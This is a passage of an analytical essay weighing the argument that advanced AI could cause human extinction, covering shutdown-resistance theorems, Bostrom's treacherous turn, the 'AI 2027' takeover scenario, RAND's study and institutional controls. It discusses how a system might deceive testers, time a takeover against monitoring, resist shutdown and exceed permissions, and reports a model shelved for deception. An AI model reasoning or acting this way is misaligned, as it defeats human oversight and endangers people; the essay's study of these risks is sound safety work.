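Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or makes a series of choices. One is that she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with unpredictable results could lead to outcomes she likes or ones she doesn't, so its expected value is usually middling, while a predictable action is more often either the best or the worst available. In one of his illustrations, Sia chooses the most predictable of three actions about 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable about 29 per cent.

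In many simple cases, she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose that keeping her desires lets her choose between two prizes, while changing them guarantees that she takes the first. Two of the three possible results require her to keep her desires, so if all three are equally likely to be the one she wants most, she keeps them two thirds of the time. Keeping one's desires is the only item on Bostrom's list of subgoals that Gallow's model supports directly. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even that in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

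Finally, Sia tends to make choices that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others, and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits nine times in ten. This strong bias comes from the same kind of counting as the theorem about shutdown, but Gallow argues that it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Random desires will often favour roulette, because it leads to more choices.

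The roulette example is contrived, since staying alive usually leaves an agent with more choices. Gallow's stronger point is that "more likely" does not mean "likely". A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be very unlikely to do either. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

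### What the mathematics supports

Some arguments don't depend on choosing goals at random. Clark starts from the goal a system actually has and argues that an early shutdown would make it harder to achieve, no matter how many other goals would favour stopping. Clark accepts that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a similar result, which Thorstad also discusses. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button.

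Thorstad replies that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, or might simply care about doing what people ask. This is a good reply for a system with some concern for people, but a system with none would stop only if it were confident that the people were right about its own goal.

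The theorems therefore support step 3 most strongly for a patient system that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power and would fall far short of its goals without it. They give some reason to expect that taking control would improve such a system's chance of success, but how much weight it would give to the harm to people depends on what it learned in training.

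## How pursuing a task could kill everyone

A system that seeks control may fail to get it, or may get it and have no reason to kill anyone. The extinction argument therefore also depends on step 4, that the system can overcome human resistance, and step 5, that people die as a result.

### What a takeover would require

A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to prevail against everyone else combined. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it probably had too few to give it such an advantage.

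Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could gain such a lead if it had the right skills. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, lists six. Strategy would help the system plan for distant goals and overcome opposition. Persuasion would win it supporters and might free it from human control. Hacking would let it steal money and computers. Technology research could give it weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity would earn money to pay for the rest. The sixth skill, improving its own intelligence, could give it any of the others it lacked.

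Bostrom calls these skills superpowers only when they substantially exceed the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so being the world's best hacker would not be enough.

A single superpower might not be enough either. One reader of the summary worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it came to own much of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would shut the stock markets rather than tolerate that. The reply seems right, and it applies to persuasion as well as wealth, because both depend on other people's cooperation. A system that relied on either would have to avoid alarming people until it had weapons or factories that worked without that cooperation.

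### The gorilla comparison

Bostrom compares our position relative to a superintelligence with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humans are physically much weaker than gorillas and mostly bear them no ill will, but have destroyed much of their forest for land and timber.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that more intelligence always brings more power. Brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, but that growth gave no animal control of the planet. Bostrom expects a superintelligence's relationship to us to be like ours to mice. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relationship to a mouse.

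Other readers attribute human power more to culture than to intelligence. People 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no writing, farms or engines, so most of our power must come from knowledge built up over generations. This is a good objection to the idea that a clever brain is enough, but it doesn't make AI much less dangerous, because AI can start with everything people have written down.

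Bostrom himself points out a more important difference. We would build the superintelligence, whereas gorillas did not design humans, test them or choose what they would care about.

The comparison with gorillas is also better evidence that we could lose control than that we could go extinct. Both gorilla species are critically endangered, but neither has died out, partly because some people want to save them. If we were in the gorillas' position, our survival might depend on whether the machines cared about us at all.

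### The treacherous turn

A system that planned to take control would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops behaving well the treacherous turn. He argues in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* that experience could leave people badly prepared for it. Driverless vehicles crash less as they become more intelligent, so people conclude that more intelligent machines are safer. Bostrom warns that this trend could reverse once machines are smart enough, with further gains in intelligence making them more dangerous.

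How long a system waits before trying to take over would depend on its chance of being caught. Suppose an attempt would have a 60 per cent chance of success today and a 95 per cent chance in two years. If there is a 10 per cent chance that people will discover and correct the system's goals before then, waiting gives it an 85.5 per cent chance overall, so it waits. If the chance of discovery is 40 per cent, waiting gives it only a 57 per cent chance, so it acts now. Better monitoring might therefore provoke an earlier attempt, which people would have a better chance of stopping.

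An AI could make a treacherous turn without trying to preserve itself. In one of Bostrom's variants, an AI expects its programmers to replace it with another that has a similar goal. It deliberately malfunctions in a way that makes the programmers think they have learned something reassuring. They shut it down and trust its successor more.

It does not require consciousness either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that training can produce strategic behaviour whether or not the system consciously strategises.

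Good behaviour alone can't rule out a treacherous turn. But AI systems probably wouldn't become perfect deceivers suddenly. Earlier systems might try to deceive people and do it badly, which would give developers a useful warning if they acted on it.

### Three ways people could die

A system in control might kill people as a side effect, because they were obstacles, or to stop them from building a rival.

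The usual illustration of a side effect is Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that an AI needn't hate people to kill them, because they are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else" (quoted in Adam Bales, *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, 2025). The atoms themselves would rarely be worth the trouble, since all human bodies together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass.

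Land and energy matter much more. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun. If an economy's energy use doubled every year from today's level, it would need all that sunlight within 13 years, leaving none for crops. If the economy used nuclear power instead, its waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Reaching that level of energy use would take about 250 years if it doubled every twenty years, which is roughly the pace of the human economy.

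People could be obstacles if they could switch the system off, sabotage its factories or refuse to leave land it wanted. But the system could disarm them, pay them or build elsewhere, and any of these might be easier than killing everyone.

A rival superintelligence would be a more serious threat to the system than an army. People who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and the second might defeat the first. Bales points out that preventing people from building a rival might require only restricting access to a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Killing everyone would make sense only if it took fewer resources or was more certain to work than restricting access. That extra certainty might matter to a system trying to eliminate all doubt about its success.

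### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors turned these ideas into a detailed story, *AI 2027* (2025). It has two endings, a "slowdown" in which people keep control and a "race" in which they die.

The race ending of *AI 2027* begins when a fictional company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is advising powerful people across the US government. *AI 2027* describes that December as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control.

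Agent-5 doesn't attack, because people could still shut it down. It convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries build robot factories in special economic zones, and by the end of 2028 these factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries make peace and agree to replace their AI systems with a shared successor, Consensus-1. The actual bargain is between the two countries' AI systems, whose goals Consensus-1 inherits.

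For a while, most diseases have cures, everyone has a generous income, and the AI appears safe. By 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 expands around people for about three months, then kills them with biological weapons and drones because it finds them too much of an impediment.

In "AI 2027", the AI kills people because they are in its way, though they can no longer put up much resistance. They lose control about two and a half years before they die. According to the paper, the takeover would still be plausible if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

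Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the scenario's account of how AI kills everyone. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that a world with such advanced technology would also have far better defences, including against disease, and that the scenario gives these powers to only one side. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending people never learn how to make AI systems loyal to them. This only partly answers Buterin, because some defences, such as clean indoor air, would work without a loyal AI. However, people might have to install them before handing most of their industry to the machines.

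Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion in their 2025 book, but their argument depends less on how extinction would happen. They compare humanity to a beginner facing a strong chess program, who can't predict its moves but can predict who will win. MIRI expects a superintelligence to surpass people in economic, scientific and military ability. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would then die because a world full of flourishing humans is almost never the most efficient way to achieve a strange goal, and the machine could get anything it needed from people more efficiently from something it designed itself.

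The chess comparison assumes that the two sides start with equal forces. A grandmaster with only a king and a pawn will lose to a competent amateur with a full set of pieces. People start with all the armies, factories and power stations, so the comparison is convincing only once the machine has acquired some of its own.

### RAND's attempt to find a way

In 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, studied whether AI could kill everyone. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis, which they tried to disprove, was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed.

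Vermeer and his colleagues asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to. They didn't count a collapse of civilisation as extinction. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so an attack would have to kill all but about one person in two million.

Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

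The researchers found it harder to dismiss pathogens as a way an AI could cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but they thought a combination of diseases could come closer to killing everyone. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers couldn't determine whether extinction by this route was likely, and they couldn't rule it out.

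RAND's researchers thought people could survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). It adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing this.

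The team concluded that in all three scenarios an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build such an AI, perhaps by accident. The report concludes that extinction is not plausible in these scenarios unless someone intends it.

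That last finding concerns a world that people still run, where an AI would have to hide a huge chemical programme from inspectors. It is consistent with the idea that people could die as a side effect. A system that already ran the world would have no inspectors to hide from, and could overheat the planet just by expanding its industry.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, makes a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Conquerors rarely kill a whole population to gain control. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The group argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

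This is a fair criticism of the study's scope. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and the great majority of them survived the occupation. The example shows that control can be much easier to achieve than extinction, and it gives no reason to think a system with control would kill everyone.

### Dependence on human industry

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because people run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips. RAND's researchers expected that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

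In *AI 2027*, the system deals with this by waiting until robots can do the work. Another RAND paper warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, which would then not need to build its own.

The timetable in *AI 2027* looks tight, though. If factories make a million robots a month at the end of 2028, and output doubles every year before and after that, they will have made about 50 million by mid-2030, or roughly one for every seventy human workers. The robots could work day and night and would no longer have to feed and clothe 8 billion people, but they would still need to run every mine, refinery and workshop that contributes to a modern chip. New designs would also take time to test, since, as Pinker says of knowledge in general, thinking can't replace experiments.

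The objection therefore works well against a sudden attack by a system that runs in rented data centres, but less well against a patient system, which could take control, keep people at their jobs, and do without them decades later. However, a longer wait would give people more chances to discover its plans.

### Several AI systems

Bales argues that if several AI systems were similarly strong, people might ally with some against the rest. AI under human control would improve people's chances of retaliating even if it were weaker.

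*AI 2027* instead depends on the two leading systems making a deal with each other. It suggests they could trust each other by jointly designing a successor bound to carry out their agreement, then gradually handing their computers over to it. If one side broke the deal when the handover was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight both its rival and the 30 per cent of its own computers that the successor already ran.

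This would work only if the systems could give a successor the right goals, which people cannot yet do reliably. If the systems couldn't either, they would have good reason to distrust the shared successor and might remain rivals.

A scenario could also start with several companies in close competition. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, imagined OpenBrain with two American competitors only a month behind, because several companies were close to the lead at the start of 2026.

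Rivalry between AI systems would help people only if at least one powerful system had a reason to protect them. A war between machines could kill people even if neither side had any interest in them, just as two armies fighting over a forest can kill the animals that live there.

### The small cost of sparing people

A system that could expand into space would give up very little by leaving people alone. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. If the system valued people even slightly more than that share of sunlight, it would leave the Earth to them.

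A system that didn't care about people at all would still take the last share of sunlight, because a small gain is better than none. It would also lose more by sparing people at first, because all of its factories would be on Earth until it had built some in space, and working around people would slow it down. Consensus-1 kills people at this stage. People who survived could also build a rival, which might take far more from the system than some sunlight.

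The disadvantages of leaving people alive might not last. A system with overwhelming power could stop people from building a rival without killing them, and a delay of a few years would matter little if its plans covered millions of years. Their survival would then depend mostly on whether the system cared about them at all, and training on human writing may well make it care somewhat.

However, a little concern might not save anyone if it was for the wrong thing. Consensus-1 scans its victims' brains and keeps the copies for study or possible revival. It also creates human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does. A system with a slight preference for humans, or for human approval, might satisfy that preference in a similar way.

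### Disempowerment without extinction

Bales assumes that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks what would happen to people. He sets extinction aside as a separate question and distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. People suffer domination if AI holds illegitimate power over them, incapacitation if they can no longer build good lives, and disenfranchisement if humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

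None of these follows just from AI becoming powerful because, as Tarsney also points out, one agent can gain power without another losing it. To argue that people would lose power, one has to show that AI would use its power over them or take resources they need.

The argument that an AI system would dominate people depends on the system being in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where it is strong enough to overpower people but weak enough that they could still threaten it or do useful work for it. Force would also have to work better for the system than trade. A system far more powerful than this would have little reason to rule people.

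A machine that finds human work useful has a reason to keep people alive, even if it controls them harshly. If robots did everything better, the machine would have less reason to dominate people, but their usefulness would no longer protect them. Evidence that AI will soon be able to do without human workers therefore makes domination less likely and extinction more likely.

Both arguments are strongest if the system's goals have no limits. Bales contrasts a system that gives advice on one share trade within the next minute with one that tries to make as much money as possible forever. The first system needs few resources and has no use for civilisation. He thinks the arguments for expecting extremely ambitious goals are speculative and the likelihood of radical disempowerment is still unsettled.

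People could lose most of their influence and still live well. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep the Earth while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way, because the systems care about people a little or because human weapons deter them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats it as a further premise that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Someone might reject that premise if they expected the machines to create a good future. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also distinguishes AI whose effects people could not stop from AI that would make the world unsurvivable for them.

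Losing control would still make extinction more likely, because the people who now make decisions mostly want humanity to survive. Suppose AI systems were in charge and each year had a one in 1,000 chance of doing something that killed everyone. Over a thousand years, the chance of extinction would be 63 per cent. If the yearly risk instead halved every century, because the arrangement became more stable, the total chance would never exceed about 18 per cent, however long the systems stayed in charge.

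## Whether such a system would be given the freedom to act

Step 4 of the extinction argument requires freedom as well as ability. A system might know how to make a dangerous virus and still have no laboratory, no money and no way to send a message. This freedom is already assumed in the paperclip story, which begins with one autonomous agent that has an endless task and wide access to the world. People could build a superintelligence without using it that way.

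### Oracles, genies and tools

Bostrom's 2014 book sorts AI systems by what people let them do. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a single command, then waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world on an open-ended mandate, so the paperclip maximiser is a sovereign with a harmful goal. A tool, such as a calculator or a route planner, has no goals and does what its user makes it do.

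The argument would fail at step 4 for an oracle, because a system that can only print text can't seize a power station. It might also fail there for a genie, since its owner could check the result of each command before giving another. For a tool, it would fail at step 2, because a system without a goal has no reason to seek survival or control.

Bostrom thinks an oracle would be easier to confine than a genie or a sovereign, but he still sees risks. An oracle whose only goal was to give correct answers could have a reason to acquire more computers, like the AI in his Riemann example. It could also slant its answers to get people to act in ways that served its goal. Bostrom suggests building several oracles with different code and information, and comparing their answers. Suppose each of three oracles has a one in ten chance of misleading its users on a question. If their faults are independent,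 the chance that all three mislead is one in a thousand. If they share a fault because they had similar training, the chance could be as high as one in ten, and their agreement would make users more confident in a false answer.

An oracle that only answers questions can also act through the people who carry out its answers. If it produces a 400-page design for a vaccine factory that nobody fully understands, and a company builds the factory anyway, the oracle has acted on the world about as effectively as if it had used robots. The company could refuse to build anything its engineers don't understand, but it would then lose much of the benefit of asking a superintelligence.

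A genie told to cure malaria might need years and thousands of decisions to do it, and in the meantime it would have much of a sovereign's freedom. Bostrom considers a genie that first describes the likely results and waits for approval. He points out that designers could add the same feature to a sovereign, so it isn't really an advantage of genies. This safeguard also works only if the description is honest and the person reading it can tell a good plan from a bad one.

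He replies that a tool that solves hard problems has to search through possible solutions, and a powerful search can find ones that its designers thought they had excluded. In one experiment he describes, researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, without the capacitor that such circuits normally need. The program produced a working circuit, which the researchers found was a crude radio that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers.

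The program that designed the circuit had no desires and wasn't trying to trick anyone. Its design shows that a tool can produce a plan its users didn't intend, but the users still had to build and run the circuit. A tool can therefore do serious harm only if its user is careless or if the search itself can take actions in the world while it runs.

### From answers to actions

Language models have made it very easy to turn an oracle into an agent. A model by itself only produces text, but a programmer can write a short program that gives it a task and a list of commands. The model writes a command, the program runs it, and the model reads the result and writes another. This continues until the model writes that it has finished.

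The same weights can therefore be used as an oracle or as an agent. A company that sells access to a model for answering questions can't easily stop a customer from adding the loop that makes it an agent. But the program that runs the loop can also limit what the model does. It can block certain commands, require a person's approval before spending money, or stop after an hour, and none of these limits depends on the model's goals.

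### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a more thorough alternative called Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Under his proposal, people would have AI that could do any intellectual task, including developing new AI, but no single system would do them all. Each service would have a bounded job and bounded resources, and would finish when it delivered its result.

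In drug development, for example, one service might propose molecules, another might predict which are poisonous, and a third might plan a trial, with people choosing between the options. None of these services would have the goal of curing the disease. The service that checks for poisons only has to produce a list of poisonous molecules, and seizing a data centre would not help it do that. AI services could speed up AI research in the same way, without any one system redesigning itself.

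Drexler's proposal undermines several steps of the argument by removing the long-term goal that makes survival useful and spreading access across systems that might check each other. He accepts that people could still build a unified superintelligent agent, but sees no strong practical need for one. He also thinks a world that already had many highly capable services would be better prepared to contain such an agent.

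The usual reply is that somebody has to coordinate the services. Suppose a project has 50 stages, each service takes a minute, and a person takes an hour to approve each result. The project takes nearly 51 hours, 50 of which are spent on human approval. A company in a hurry will want another AI to pass the results along, choose the next stage and fix whatever goes wrong. That AI chooses actions to bring about an outcome, so it is an agent, even if every service it coordinates is harmless.

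This reply shows why companies would be tempted to build agents, but not that the agents must have unlimited tasks. The coordinator could have a budget, a deadline and no access to anything outside the project. Drexler's design would still reduce the danger if people kept to it, but the technology doesn't force them to, and AI companies have put a great deal of effort into general-purpose agents since 2019.

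### Whether institutions would slow it down

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think institutions largely control how fast AI gains real power. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should control too, and say that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They expect the largest effects to take decades.

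Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a new AI method from the products that companies build with it and from people's decisions to use those products. A breakthrough can make the first step very fast and leave the others slow. They call AI a "normal technology", but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

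Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish writes that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will be more powerful, and look for ways to control it, while Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can intervene at the step from capability to power.

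Hospitals and courts provide some good evidence that institutions are cautious about using AI to make decisions about people. In a list of about 50 uses of machine learning for such decisions, such as predicting who will commit a crime, most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this give hospitals a reason to be careful, and regulators often require them to be.

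*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption, and that the most important of them are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Hospitals may be slow to buy an official system, but the reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking their institutions.

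Consulting a chatbot isn't the same as giving it control, just as a doctor who asks for a second opinion still writes the prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an estimate that although 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. But an average across the whole economy is a poor measure of the danger, because a system could be absent from every hospital in the country and still have wide access inside the company that built it.

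Luuk tried to measure how much institutions could slow down a superintelligence that had to ask for permission. In his simulation of digital work, a superintelligent agent made all the available discoveries 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred possible discoveries also required a slow authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast. The same delay slows the faster agent proportionally more because its work takes less time. For example, if one agent needs 10 days of work and another needs 86, and both must also wait 32 days for approvals, they finish in 42 and 118 days.

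The result depends on the agent waiting for approval. A real superintelligence might forge a signature or persuade an official to skip a step, which the simulated one can't do. Luuk also warns of a danger that requires no new discoveries. If equipment that could cause a catastrophe already exists and the system lacks only a narrow permission to use it, the system's intelligence matters less than who holds that permission.

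### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on slow adoption, but they also want companies to audit AI systems before using them, monitor them afterwards and follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. These are ordinary methods in computer security, and they can work even when nobody is sure what a system's goals are.

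The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they provide more time, but doubts that they will work against something much more intelligent. It points out that the CIA presumably has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its own employees work for Russia. The analogy is good, but it shows the need for controls as well as loyalty. Spy agencies limit what each employee can see because they can't be certain whom to trust.

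Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, objects to defining superintelligence as AI that can get past any security. This definition makes superintelligence uncontrollable by definition and implies that security can do almost nothing to prevent extinction. Korman thinks this belief is dangerous because it leads people to neglect the measures that would stop real breaches.

Bostrom's definition doesn't have this fault, since it requires only that a system greatly exceed humans at thinking. Whether such a system could escape depends partly on how it is confined. A program on an isolated computer that can only answer yes or no to one trained operator would have very few ways to escape. But nobody would spend billions of dollars on a superintelligence to use it like that, so the more realistic question is how much safety people would give up to make it useful.

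### What changed in the 2026 restatement

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view with Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which also announced a new research organisation called STABL. They still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. They say many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics believe a superintelligence would simply override such limits, and they reject that belief.

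They concede a good deal, however. They now state plainly that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. The 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI would not require drastic intervention, while the new one says that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". These claims address slightly different things and don't contradict each other, but the later essay expresses much less trust in existing institutions.

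Their main evidence for caution about self-improvement is that AI does better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" research papers written by frontier agents. This fits the evidence that AI has improved fastest where a program can grade the work. The extinction argument, though, is about later systems than the ones they tested.

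Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which may be their most important concession. If many groups have such models, society can't rely on every one of them to be careful. If ten organisations each have an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping their system confined, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues respond by making resilience central, so that one escaped system could do less damage. That would help if the other nine organisations still had working systems of their own, but much less if the escaped system was far more capable than the others.

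### Pinker's engineers and GPT-6.1 Astra

Pinker thinks competent engineers would never give a superintelligent system the freedom to cause human extinction. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he mocked the idea that people could be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. Engineers normally develop a technology in stages and test it before anyone depends on it. In September 2026, he still called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including the paperclip maximiser.

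Two days after he published that letter, OpenAI did roughly what he would have predicted and confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

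This is evidence for Pinker's view. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, but it tested the model, disliked the results and held it back. Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delay was therefore short, as one would expect if engineers were fixing a fault.

The case also shows why the fault is hard to fix. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement on its predecessor, especially at handling tasks without human help. Customers want an agent that doesn't keep stopping to ask questions, but one that stops too rarely will sometimes do things its user would have forbidden. Whether an agent stops often enough may depend on circumstances that the developers never tested.

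GPT-6.1 Astra failed in ways that the tests could detect. A system that planned a treacherous turn would try to pass them, so Pinker's argument depends on tests that work even on a system with a reason to cheat. Civil engineering is a poor guide here because a bridge doesn't perform differently when it is being inspected.

A developer may also release a system after tests show that it is dangerous. GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1, was the first that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release to add safety testing, then launched the model in September and limited its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. That may well have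 been a reasonable compromise, but OpenAI still knowingly released a system with dangerous abilities and relied on safeguards to contain them.

### Who gains from talk of inevitability

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, questions how people talk about this choice in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). He argues that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often the ones building it. If the technology is both inevitable and terribly dangerous, a company can present itself as the responsible guardian that must build it first. He says the same story helps justify enormous investment and draws attention away from present harms, such as software that monitors warehouse workers.

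O'Sullivan uses the phrase "the manufacture of inevitability" for the way executives describe progress as a natural force. He argues that progress consists of decisions about money, staff and computers, and that other decisions would lead to a different outcome. He wants workers, communities and citizens' assemblies to have a say in these decisions, and suggests that developers might have to show that a system is safe before deploying it.

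His account of motives doesn't refute the extinction argument. A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and Bostrom set out the paperclip scenario in 2003, before anyone was using it to raise billions of dollars. Many of those who now repeat the warning want the companies to stop, so they are unlikely to be doing it for the companies' benefit.

But O'Sullivan is right that people grant the freedom to act. Wide access doesn't come automatically with intelligence, though proponents of the argument often assume it does. His best example, however, makes the danger look worse. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that profit mattered more than saving humanity.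 If so, we should expect profit to prevail again when somebody proposes confining a very profitable AI system.

### Why companies give AI more freedom

Supervising an AI agent costs money, and it prevents fewer losses as the agent improves. Suppose a company spends $50 to check each piece of an agent's work, and one unchecked piece in a hundred contains a mistake that costs the company $2,000. The average loss is $20 per piece, so the company saves $30 by not checking. If a better agent makes such a mistake only once in a thousand pieces, the saving rises to $48. The company would have the same incentive if the rarer mistakes were far worse, as long as someone else bore the losses.

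Coding agents show how quickly people can give AI systems freedom to act. In 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a survey in which 62 per cent of programmers used AI to help them code. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing many research tasks without help, and mathematicians could leave Claude working for weeks. In each of these arrangements a person chooses the task, but nobody reads every command before the computer runs it.

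Competition also puts pressure on companies not to pause. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A company that pauses can lose customers to a rival that doesn't. OpenAI's decision shows that competition doesn't always prevent a pause, but a pause becomes more expensive the longer it lasts.

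A system may also act before anyone decides to release it. Developers have to run a model to train and test it, and they increasingly use new models to do their own research. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 involved a model that OpenAI had not released or publicly named, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated it. OpenAI says the risk of a model taking harmful, unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as public use. After the breach, it paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring.

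A system that acts from inside a laboratory is a serious problem for the view that AI is normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of development doesn't directly matter. But slow adoption by hospitals and caution from regulators offer little protection against such a system. Companies have other safeguards, though the company that controls them also gains the most from using the model. OpenAI, for example, now monitors its models' full work records, including their written reasoning, and can block internal use of a model that fails an alignment test.

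### What kind of deployment the argument needs

The extinction argument requires a system that can take a long series of actions without anyone checking each one, and that has some way to gain more access than people first gave it. The system doesn't have to be a sovereign with an endless mandate. An agent with a bounded task could meet both conditions if the task was long and the controls were weak, and an oracle could meet them if people carried out its plans without understanding them.

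The argument would fail if people used only certain forms of AI, such as an oracle whose answers they can verify for themselves, or services with short tasks and fixed permissions. Everyone would have to keep to these forms, because a single badly confined system might cause extinction if it had no strong rivals.

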